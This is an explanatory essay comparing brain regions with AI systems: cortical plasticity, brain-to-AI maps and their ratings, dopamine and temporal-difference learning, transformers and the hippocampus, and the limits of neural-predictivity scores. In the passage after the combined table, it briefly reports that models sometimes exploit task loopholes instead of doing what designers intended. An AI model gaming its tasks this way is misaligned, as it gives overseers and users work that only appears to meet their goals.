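In people blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to sounds, and even when they follow sentences or do mathematics. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) reports that this cortex is sensitive to grammar and to the difficulty of equations, which have little in common with vision. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, argue that the same patch of infant cortex can develop quite different functions, depending on experience and on the signals its built-in connections bring.

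Other areas seem to keep their function but change the sense they use. One area responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people and to the feel of hand shapes in blind people. Makin and Krakauer describe a similar result in deaf cats, from experiments that cooled parts of the auditory cortex to switch them off temporarily. When researchers cooled a region that hearing cats use to locate sounds, deaf cats had trouble locating things by sight, but hearing cats did not. Cooling the primary auditory cortex didn't affect the deaf cats' vision. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the higher areas received some signals from other senses all along, and that deafness or blindness only strengthens those signals.

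Language and mathematics are harder to explain this way. Makin and Krakauer reply that the experiments have too many confounding factors. In one well-known study, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. The pulses did more harm there than over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex only assists with touch. The effects of the pulses can also spread to other regions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. But they don't think stronger versions of old inputs can fully explain why parts of the visual cortex respond to particular cognitive tasks and to their difficulty.

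Brain scans of infants suggest that some of the necessary connections are there from the start. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared 475 two-week-old infants with 50 sighted adults and 30 blind adults, all scanned at rest. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas beyond the primary one was more closely linked to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults and in infants, the prefrontal links were stronger. So vision may produce the sighted pattern, though the comparison can't rule out that the connections would have changed with age anyway.

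Restoring sight provides another test. Makin and Krakauer cite children born with dense cataracts who could see something immediately after surgery, even at the age of 12, and fell for a familiar visual illusion. That would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. But *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* points out that such people usually still have severe visual impairments, and that each week of delay before surgery reduces how sharp their vision becomes. The basic layout of the visual cortex seems to survive without vision, but normal sight needs early experience.

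A built-in layout and learning can work together to make brain regions specialise in faces. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys they had raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face patches, although the monkeys did develop patches for other categories and a normal map of visual space. Monkeys that do see faces develop face patches in much the same places from one animal to the next. In people blind from birth, touching a face activates the fusiform face area, according to studies that Xiao and colleagues review. The animals' experience seems to determine whether a patch specialises in faces, while something present earlier makes that location suitable.

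The same is true of reading. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* notes that reading is one of the skills for which people develop new specialised areas. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so evolution can't have produced a region for reading. But the reading area is in nearly the same place from one literate person to the next.

### What genes set up before birth

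Genes explain part of this consistency. In an embryo, a protein called FGF8 is most concentrated at the front of the developing cortex and becomes scarcer towards the back. Its concentration affects which genes are active in each place, and so which areas form there. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of FGF8 at the back of the cortex in mouse embryos. Some of the mice developed a second, partial copy of the area that handles touch from the whiskers.

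These patterns don't depend on signals from the senses. Mutant mice whose cortex receives no axons from the thalamus still have a largely normal pattern of gene activity across the cortex at birth. But input from the thalamus matters later. In 2013, Shen-Ju Chou and colleagues prevented the visual thalamus from sending its axons to the cortex in mice, and the primary visual area never became fully distinct from the higher visual areas around it.

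Readers of Cannell's essay had objected that brain regions are consistently placed. He replied that location could explain much of the pattern, with each area specialising in whatever input is nearest. The mouse experiments show that this can't be the whole explanation. His critics also asked why people who are born unable to recognise faces don't use another part of the cortex to do it, as a fully general learner presumably could.

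Adult areas also differ in their cells and layers. The motor cortex, for example, has only a faint layer 4, the layer that receives most signals from the thalamus in sensory areas. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted nearly 24,000 cells from a visual area and a frontal area of the mouse cortex by which genes were active in them. The two areas shared almost all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one area.

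This rules out a strict version of cortical uniformity, in which every area starts out identical. A looser version could still be true, in which all areas share one basic learning circuit but its settings and long-range connections vary between areas. Engineers make similar adjustments when they give the layers of an artificial network different sizes. The differences may instead mean that some areas use a different algorithm altogether. Nobody understands how the cortex learns well enough to tell which is true.

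### A part that learns and a part that steers

Cortical uniformity applies only to the cortex. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the whole brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, much as Chen and Macosko do. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are at first no more useful than those of an untrained network. The steering subsystem contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and reflexes. Byrnes uses it to explain why a foal can walk within hours of birth.

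A cortex doesn't have to be uniform to learn from scratch. It could use 180 different algorithms, as long as none of them started with any useful knowledge. Genes would still matter, because they supply the learning algorithms, the initial large-scale wiring and the drives.

One difficulty for this theory is explaining how an innate drive can attach to something learned. Taste nerves reach the brainstem by a fixed route, so genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar. But genes can't specify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a cake. In Byrnes's account, part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the brainstem's reactions. After a child has eaten cake a few times, the sight of cake produces a prediction of sweetness. The brainstem can respond to this prediction somewhat as it would to the taste, so the child wants the cake before tasting it.

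On this view, a count of cortical areas greatly overstates the number of things an engineer has to build. The learning subsystem might need only suitable starting connections and a handful of learning algorithms, with more than one algorithm because the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum have different circuits. The steering subsystem has many specialised circuits, but an AGI could do without most of them because it doesn't have to do things like swallow or keep warm. Byrnes thinks it would need a few drives, including something like curiosity. Much of his work is about which drives would make such a system safe.

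In 2025, he restated the view more boldly, arguing that human intelligence has a fairly simple core, roughly the learning algorithm of the cortex, which today's language models lack. He expects that once researchers discover this core, AI could quickly go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, using much less computing power than the leading models do. Part of his evidence is that people can learn quantum physics or run a large company, although they did not evolve to do either.

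Critics of this general approach disagree about where the difficulty lies. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that powerful minds depend on many specific tools and pieces of knowledge, so no single discovery is likely to matter so much. Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* criticises AI research for concentrating on the cortex when several learning and memory systems beneath it also support complex thought. This objection is stronger against Sutskever's answer, which considers only the cortex, than against Byrnes's theory, which includes some of those systems.

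The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour isn't learned, and that animals learn quickly because evolution gave them useful initial wiring. Byrnes can attribute many innate behaviours to the steering subsystem and count the cortex's initial wiring as part of its learning algorithm. But the more the cortex's success depends on that wiring, the more complex the algorithm is, and the more an engineer would have to discover to make it work.

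## Which brain regions have been given an artificial counterpart?

Several researchers have published lists that pair brain regions with AI systems. Most of the lists rate the AI counterparts for vision, hearing and language as the most advanced. They agree much less about the other regions, partly because the researchers defined a match differently.

### How the maps were made

Thompson's 2021 chart in *AI + the human brain* has nine rows, two each for the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes and one each for the occipital lobe, cerebellum and brainstem. A battery icon in each row shows his "best guess" at progress, with green meaning significant progress but not completion.

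He set a low bar for what counted as a counterpart. One row of his chart combined touch, taste and the sense of time and space, and he listed only two systems for it, both of which predict which flavours people will like. For the brainstem, he listed "general monitoring", although measuring a heartbeat is different from keeping it going. GPT-3 appears under both decision-making and reading, which counts against the idea that each function needs its own network.

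The most detailed ratings come from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents*, a book-length survey with 48 authors. They took each region's functions mainly from neuroscience textbooks and rated AI research on each function as well-developed (L1), partially developed (L2) or underexplored (L3). The relevant chapter, which RealKM reposted, gives a short reason for each rating but no measured threshold, so the ratings are the authors' judgement. They gave L1 only to visual recognition, speech recognition, language use and simple reflexes.

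This scale mixes up how well systems perform with how much research there has been. Lifelong learning gets an L3 because networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data. But researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989, so it is unsolved rather than underexplored. Control of the body's internal state, such as blood pressure, also gets an L3, but for a different reason, which is that chatbots have no body to regulate.

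*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reuses Liu's brain diagram and its levels, so the two papers amount to one assessment. It adds a table that pairs brain regions with types of network that handle similar problems. The table matches the occipital lobe with convolutional networks, the hippocampus with recurrent networks, and the auditory cortex with transformers. It also has a row for synaptic plasticity, which is a process that occurs throughout the brain rather than a region.

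The table also matches the prefrontal cortex with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Liu and colleagues match reinforcement learning with the basal ganglia instead. They cite a 1999 proposal by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya that the basal ganglia learn from rewards, the cerebellum learns from errors, and the cortex finds patterns without either. Developers now use versions of all three kinds of learning to train a single language model, which first learns to predict text, then copies example answers, and then practises for rewards.

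*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists networks that researchers trained on a task the brain can do and then compared with the brain's activity instead of its performance. The list covers vision, hearing, language, smell, movement, the hippocampus and the frontal lobe, but gives no ratings. It has no section for emotion, the cerebellum or the brainstem. Smell is missing from Thompson's chart and Liu's ratings.

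A region can appear on this list even if AI does its job badly. Recurrent networks trained on movement tasks develop activity like that of the motor cortex, but robots are still clumsier than people. Mineault and colleagues say that regions not involved in the senses or movement remain hard to understand, partly because there were no good artificial models of some tasks, such as reasoning.

### The maps combined

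The table combines these maps. Liu and colleagues published the ratings in 2025, and the last column describes AI systems in late 2026.

| Region | Function credited to it | AI counterparts named | Rating in 2025 | What systems can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital lobe | Vision | Convolutional networks, CLIP | L1 for recognition, L2 for understanding scenes | Recognise objects and answer detailed questions about photographs, charts and video |
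| Temporal lobe | Hearing and language | Speech recognisers, large language models | L1 | Hold fluent spoken conversations and translate between many languages |
| Hippocampus | Memory for events, finding one's way | Recurrent networks, added memory modules | L3 (partly out of date) | Save and search notes on earlier work, though ordinary use doesn't change their weights |
| Prefrontal cortex | Planning, decisions, self-control | MuZero, GPT-3, reinforcement learning | L2 for planning, L3 for flexibility and self-control (out of date for flexibility) | Complete many programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, and change approach when one fails |
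| Basal ganglia | Learning from reward, choosing actions | Reinforcement learning | L2 (reasons out of date) | Learn mathematics and programming from rewards, as well as games |
| Cerebellum | Coordinating and timing movement | Robot controllers | L2 for coordination, L3 for timing | Walk, run and handle familiar objects, with less dexterity than people |
| Amygdala | Emotion | Sentiment analysis, reward functions | L3 | Recognise and imitate emotion in text and speech, with no accepted evidence of feeling any |
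| Hypothalamus | Drives such as hunger | Rewards for curiosity | L3 | Pursue goals that people set, with no bodily needs |

The L3 rating for flexibility is now the most outdated. Liu and colleagues wrote that AI systems rigidly follow what they have learned and struggle to change strategy partway through a task, but current models often switch approaches when one isn't working. The same rating also covers self-control, where it still seems fair, because models sometimes exploit a loophole in a task instead of doing what its designers wanted.

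A scale with only three levels can also hide a lot of progress. Planning got an L2 in 2025 because language models could follow several steps of reasoning "to some extent". AI agents can now work through much longer tasks, but planning might well still get an L2 today, since nobody would call it solved.

Some of the reasons for these ratings were already weak in 2025. Liu and colleagues based their rating for reward learning on successes in games and some robotic tasks, although developers were by then also using reward learning to train language models in mathematics. They gave attention an L2, arguing that a transformer's attention is fixed once training ends. The weights are fixed, but the network recalculates which words matter to which for each input, and an instruction in the prompt can change the result.

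Ratings can also depend on the program around a network. Qureshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles in a test when it reasoned step by step, and 74% when a program had it explore several lines of reasoning and evaluate them. Anyone rating GPT-4's planning would have to specify whether the rating included such a program.

### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

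Reward learning has one of the most exact matches in the table, because an equation from computer science closely describes the activity of some brain cells. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning as a way for machines to learn to predict rewards. At each moment t, the learner has an estimate V(t) of the reward still to come. It then calculates an error, which *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* defines like this:

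δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things have gone better than expected, so the learner raises V(t) by a fraction of the error. If the error is negative, the learner lowers V(t).

Suppose a light always comes on one step before a monkey gets juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the learner corrects half of each error, V at the moment of the juice rises to 0.5. On the next trial, the error at the juice is 0.5, and another error of 0.5 appears one step earlier because the light now leads to a moment with a value of 0.5.

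After many trials, the monkey expects the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The monkey can't predict the light, so the error when it turns on is now 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported this pattern in monkeys in 1997, as *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts. They recorded midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, into areas including the basal ganglia. The neurons fired more when the monkeys got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue predicted the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, they fired less than usual.

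Later experiments found that the match extends to finer details. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which the chance of a reward increased towards the end. The neurons' responses closely followed the size of the error as it changed from step to step. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* also reports that when a reward comes late, the neurons' firing drops at the expected moment and rises when the reward arrives.

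Dopamine firing doesn't match the TD prediction error perfectly. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, point out that dopamine neurons fire very little at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. Positive errors therefore show up more strongly than negative ones. The signal also isn't obvious in every neuron. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that in normal rats, 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly after unexpected rewards, and 7 did when expected rewards were missing.

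Dopamine neurons also respond to information that the simplest form of temporal-difference learning can't use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) taught rats that one sound came before another, and later that the second sound meant food. The first sound then produced a dopamine response, even though it had never come before food. A basic temporal-difference learner would have given the first sound no value, because the second sound didn't yet predict food when the learner heard the two in sequence. The dopamine response seems to have reflected an inference that the first sound also predicted food.

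Even a perfect match would cover only part of reward learning, because the reward r(t) is an input to the equation. In most AI training, a programmer supplies the reward as a fixed rule. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain has to generate its own rewards, which come from many separate drives and change with the animal's state and age. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty person until the thirst has gone. Researchers do not know how the brain calculates most of its rewards. Songbirds are one of the better-understood cases. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own attempt sounds better than expected.

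Language model training can also differ from the equation. In group relative policy optimisation, a popular method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This still measures whether an answer did better than expected, but the basic method has no estimate V(t) that changes as the answer unfolds, so every step of a good answer gets equal credit. In the October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained that rewarding only the final result also reinforces any wrong steps along the way.

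### The hippocampus and the transformer

The hippocampus has several proposed counterparts. Qureshi and colleagues matched it to recurrent networks. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) compares it to a mechanism that a model uses to look up specific information, and compares the model's weights to the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind compared the hippocampus to the context window, the recent text that a transformer can use at one time.

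The most precise comparison is in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021). The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. The entorhinal cortex next to it contains grid cells, which each fire at many places in a regular triangular pattern. Whittington and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer that had to find its way around would develop similar units.

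In training, the network moved between locations on a grid and predicted what it would observe next. For example, it might start at a cat, then go north to a dog, east to a frog, and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should predict the cat. It has never gone west from the pig, so it can't answer from memory alone. It has to learn that going north, east, south, and west brings it back to where it started.

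A transformer normally compares each part of its input with the others and gives more weight to the ones that seem relevant. Whittington and colleagues changed this so that the network compared only positions, and could look back only at what it had already seen:

retrieved observation = softmax(e·Eᵀ / √d) · X

In this equation, e is a list of d numbers representing the current position, E contains the earlier positions, and X contains what the network observed at each of them. Multiplying e by Eᵀ scores how similar each earlier position is to the current one. Softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to 1. As a result, the network mostly retrieves what it observed the last time it was at this position.

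They also changed how the network represents position. An ordinary transformer's position codes reflect only the order of the words. The new network calculated its position code from its previous position and its latest move, using learned weights. After training, some units in the position code had firing patterns like those of grid cells, and the units that calculated the softmax weights behaved like place cells.

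Whittington and colleagues then traced this to a mathematical similarity between transformers and an earlier model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which stores each memory as a combination of a place and an observation. With a few simplifications, its formula for retrieving an observation becomes α(e·Eᵀ)·X, where α is a constant, which is the transformer's formula without softmax. If the present position has a similarity of 3 to one memory and 1 to another, the older model weights them in a ratio of 3 to 1. Softmax, leaving out the division by √d, weights them by about 7.4 to 1, so it gives the closer memory more of the weight.

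Whittington and colleagues stress that the link is between a transformer and a *model* of the hippocampus. That model could be wrong about the brain. The language models that people use also lack the changes that produced the grid-like units. People with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech, so the comparison can't explain language unless other parts of the brain work in a similar way, as Whittington and colleagues suggest the cortex might.

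The hippocampus helps to form memories that can last for years, while the contents of a context window are lost when it is cleared, unless a program saves them elsewhere. This difference helps explain why the hippocampus appears on Mineault's list but gets an L3 from Liu and colleagues. Networks have units that resemble its cells, but AI systems don't yet keep learning from experience as people do throughout their lives.

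The rows for memory and reward aren't independent either. In the rat study with 44 neurons, the dopamine signals that reflected the animals' expectations depended on the hippocampus. An engineer who copied only the dopamine system would still need another source for those expectations.

### Disagreements about what is missing

Karpathy made an informal map in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He compared the transformer to a piece of cortical tissue, the written reasoning of recent models to the prefrontal cortex, and reinforcement learning to part of what the basal ganglia do. He couldn't identify a clear counterpart for the hippocampus, and thought nobody had really reproduced the amygdala or many of the brain's older structures. He suggested AI might be able to skip the cerebellum, but Liu and colleagues say comparisons with AI should include it because it shows how much human intelligence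 depends on fine control of the body.

Other writers would mark different gaps:

- *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that larger models have reproduced the back of the cortex but still lack a prefrontal cortex. It compares them to patients with prefrontal damage, who speak fluently and know many facts but can't carry out a plan with several steps.
- *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) describes a network with modules named after the thalamus, hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal cortex. Its list of missing parts includes the basal ganglia, the anterior cingulate cortex (which detects conflicts) and the systems that release dopamine and similar chemicals.
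- *Position* (2026) calls the hippocampus's explicit memory the cornerstone for AGI.
- *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends adding three abilities, not regions: taking actions, building complex ideas from simpler parts, and remembering particular events.

Some of these lists describe different things. For example, the basal ganglia are missing from one experimental network, but reinforcement learning is a mature field. Karpathy and *Beyond Scaling* do disagree about the prefrontal cortex, and they have no shared test that would settle whether current models deserve some credit for it, as Karpathy thinks, or almost none.

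### How the rows determine the score

The percentage of brain regions matched depends on which ratings count as a match. In the combined table, two of the eight regions have L1 as their first rating, so the score is 25% if only L1 counts. If L2 also counts, the score is five out of eight, or 62.5%.

The score depends just as much on the number of rows. Suppose a generous assessor also accepts the hippocampus, so that only emotion and drives are missing. AI has then matched 6 of 8 rows, or 75%. A second assessor agrees about every system but thinks those two rows are too broad. She splits emotion into fear, anger, disgust, joy and sadness, and drives into hunger, thirst, sleep, parental care and curiosity. If none of these has a match, the score falls to 6 of 16, or 37.5%.

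A third assessor leaves emotion and drives as they are but splits each of the six matched rows into five matched functions. This gives a score of 30 of 32, or about 94%, even though all three assessors agree about what AI can do.

The existing maps divide some functions more finely than others. Liu and colleagues rate memory for events twice, once under the temporal lobe and once under the limbic system, so a simple tally of their ratings would count the same gap twice. They rate drives once, although the hypothalamus has separate circuits for many of them.

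Counting rows also makes sense only if every gap is worth filling. Liu and colleagues say that the aim isn't necessarily to copy every part of human cognition, and they warn that giving AI its own motivations could be dangerous. If developers heed that warning, they will leave the row for drives empty.

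## If a network predicts brain activity, does it compute what the brain computes?

For comparisons like those on Mineault and colleagues' list, researchers usually measure neural predictivity, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts brain recordings. Some networks score very well, but a high score isn't enough to show that a network works as the brain does, because the score also depends on how noisy the recordings are, which items the researchers hold out for the test, and how flexible the fit is.

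### How the test works

The standard test has five steps:

1. Show a set of images or sentences to an animal or a person, and record activity at many places in the brain.
2. Give the same items to a network, and save the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. Using most of the items, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best predicts each recording.
4. Apply the same weights to the remaining items, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
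5. Divide by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach with such noisy recordings.

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the version used in Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision networks. Monkeys saw 2,560 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded activity at 88 sites in area V4, midway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, near the end of that pathway.

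A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a network has one unit. For four images, the unit's activity is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a neuron fires 5, 9, 11 and 15 times a second. The best-fitting line is

predicted rate = 5.2 + 3.2 × activity

Four new images produce activity of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the line predicts 6.8, 10, 13.2 and 16.4 spikes a second. The neuron actually fires 8, 6, 12 and 10 times a second, and the correlation is 0.6. Three of the four predictions are too high, but that doesn't matter, because correlation depends only on whether the predictions and the firing rates are high and low for the same images.

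Because neurons are noisy, even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. To measure the noise, researchers show each image several times and correlate the average of half the responses with the average of the other half. If that correlation is 0.47, a standard correction for having only half the data in each average gives 2 × 0.47 / (1 + 0.47) = 0.64. The ceiling is the square root of this, 0.8, so a network whose predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the measured responses scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) uses the same correction and repeats the fit with ten random divisions of the images, holding out a fifth for testing each time.

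Researchers who report explained variance square these numbers. The network in the example then predicts 36% of all the variance, or 56% of the variance that any model could explain. The same result can therefore appear in a paper as 0.6, 75%, 36% or 56%.

In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a network's predictions for 355 neurons in the primary visual cortex had an average correlation of 0.56 with the recordings. The maximum possible correlation was 0.851, so the network reached 66% of the maximum. It came within 10% of the maximum for 54 of the neurons.

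Researchers often drop the noisiest recordings before scoring a network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 networks with recordings from two macaques that saw 22,248 photographs. The analysis keeps only the 298 of 576 IT channels that responded reliably enough, so the scores describe only places that respond consistently to still pictures.

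### Object recognition

The best-known result for vision dates from 2014. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared thousands of convolutional networks with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques. The networks that categorised objects better also predicted the recordings better, although nobody had designed them to fit brain data. The final layer of the best network predicted about half of the explainable variance at a typical IT site, well above earlier models.

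*STSBench* calls this a landmark study and notes that later work matched the order of a network's layers to that of the brain's visual areas. Early layers best predict the primary visual cortex (V1), and later layers best predict V4 and IT. This suggests that learning to recognise objects can lead a network and a brain to broadly similar representations.

But a network can predict visual areas well without arranging its representations in the same order. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on human brain scans instead of on an object-recognition task. A network with one chain of layers for areas V1 to V4 learned a hierarchy, but another with a separate branch for each area predicted the scans accurately without learning one.

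The link between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts brain activity also weakened as networks improved. The 2018 Brain-Score paper reported that above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks no longer reliably matched the brain better.

### What "close to 100%" meant for language

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people's language areas. GPT2-xl, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, did best overall. It scored close to 100% on two of the sets, while earlier models had typically reached 30–50%.

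These scores are percentages of the noise ceiling, and the ceilings were low. The last two columns of the table come from multiplying each score by its ceiling, so they are approximate.

| Recordings | Ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-xl's score | Implied raw correlation | Share of all variance predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of people reading short passages | 0.32 | About 100% | 0.32 | About 10% |
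| Electrode recordings of people reading sentences word by word | 0.17 | About 100% | 0.17 | About 3% |
| Brain scans of people listening to stories | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 | About 0.4% |

So even on the best set of recordings, GPT2-xl left about nine-tenths of the variance unexplained. Much of that is presumably noise, which no model should predict. But because the ceilings are low, we can't use these recordings to tell a model that fully matches the language areas from one that matches only their most consistent responses. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues quote a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT cortex.

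Dividing by a small ceiling also makes a score sensitive to how researchers estimate that ceiling. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used a different procedure on the same reading data and got ceilings of 0.09 and 0.14 for the two experiments. A raw correlation of 0.09 would be 28% of the ceiling in the table, but 100% of the 0.09 ceiling. In the same paper, a small model called SmolLM2-360M averaged about 50% across five datasets, but its scores were often above 100% on the reading data and at most 5% on one set of story recordings.

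Another problem is how researchers choose the test items. If they divide sentences at random, sentences from one topic appear in both the fitting data and the test. A model can then gain some of its score by recognising the topic. When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the fitting data, the raw correlations of trained models fell by half.

The 2021 analysis had another flaw, which its developers describe on the page for their code, *neural-nlp*. They gave each model the sentences on each topic together, in a fixed order, and later noticed that the participants hadn't seen them that way.

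Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). They found no such relationship for the other language tasks they tried. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* suggests instead that predicting words may be a good way to learn general features of language, which would help to predict brain activity whatever the brain is optimised for. One of Schrimpf's own results fits this explanation, since the middle layers of the models predicted brain activity better than the output layer, which is closest to the model's guess about the next word.

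### What happens as language models train

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight language models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points during training. Up to about 128 million tokens, the models matched the brain's language areas no better than they had before training. The match then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and stayed level for the rest of the 300 billion tokens.

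Grammar scores followed much the same course, but scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the match with the brain levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language areas mainly represent the structure of language. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens of training, one model began to predict one hemisphere of the brain better than the other, just as it started to write well-formed prose. This gap didn't follow the model's progress in mathematics or common sense.

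Larger models don't clearly match the brain better either. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes studies in which scores rise with model size, but also one in which the advantage shrank or reversed after researchers allowed for the larger number of units, which gives the linear fit more inputs. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, the average match was lower at 6.9 billion weights than at 1 billion.

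This makes a model's score for the language areas a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because models can improve a lot without the score changing. A better test would compare reasoning in models with activity in the brain areas people use for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues explain that suitable recordings mostly don't exist yet. The sentences in public datasets don't reliably engage the reasoning areas, and many experiments on those areas give only one measurement for a whole block of problems.

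### Predicting the network from the brain

The standard test checks whether the network predicts the brain but not whether the brain predicts the network, so it can miss a large mismatch. Suppose a network has three units with activity a, b and c, and a brain has two neurons that respond with a + b and a − b. The network predicts both neurons perfectly, so it scores 100%. In the other direction, a is half the sum of the two neurons' responses and b is half the difference, but c can't be recovered from them. A third of the network therefore has no counterpart in the brain.

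Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto tested for this by using recordings from monkey IT cortex to predict the activity of units in vision networks. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) says they used 1,320 pictures of ten objects, such as a bear, a car and a face, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects in other styles, including outlines and drawings. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026) adds that the recordings came from 288 sites in two macaques, which had to tell the objects apart in 45 tasks (the number of possible pairs).

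The preprint *Reverse Predictivity* reports that networks could explain about 50% of the variance in the recordings and still contain many units that the recordings couldn't predict. The researchers also used each monkey's recordings to predict the other's, and this worked about equally well in both directions. The 288 recorded sites are a tiny sample of the IT cortex, but if the sample were too small to predict anything well, one monkey's neurons should also have been hard to predict from the other's. The unpredicted units could still resemble neurons in a part of the brain that this experiment didn't record.

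The units that *could* be predicted from brain activity were also better than the other units at predicting how people and monkeys performed on the tasks. According to Exame, making a network larger or optimising it for a single task helped it predict brain activity but made the network harder to predict from brain activity. So a network can rise in the usual ranking while more of its internal activity becomes unlike the brain's.

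Most recordings for these tests come from animals that are only looking at pictures. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, two monkeys viewed the same 1,320 images both passively and while telling objects apart. The researchers expected 38 networks built for object recognition to match the brain better during the task, but found a weaker match.

### Networks with no training

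A network can predict brain activity fairly well without having learned to do what the brain does. In 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University found that some convolutional networks with almost no training predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people fairly well. The best of these networks came close to a standard network trained on more than a million photographs. It was important that they had very large numbers of filters and pooled the filters' outputs over small areas of the image. Adding units helped much less in transformers and in networks without convolution.

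Untrained language models also predict brain activity better than one might expect. GPT2-xl with random weights averaged about 51% in the 2021 study. Random word codes with as many dimensions but no network averaged less than 15%, so the number of dimensions alone didn't explain the result. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that combining information across words mattered most. Even a simple average of the words' codes matched the brain better than a design that considered only the last word. Under their stricter test, untrained models still reached about half the score of trained ones.

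These results suggest that a network's layout accounts for part of its resemblance to the brain, which fits the earlier evidence that the brain's initial wiring matters. A vision network with random weights can match visual cortex fairly well even though it can't name the object in a picture, so a match like that doesn't imply that a network can do visual cortex's job.

### Eleven thousand attempts at grid cells

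Another kind of evidence comes from single units that resemble particular neurons. In 2018, two groups reported that networks trained to track their position from their own movements developed units like grid cells. This suggested that the brain has grid cells because they are a natural solution to that problem. The grid-like units in Whittington and colleagues' transformer could be interpreted the same way.

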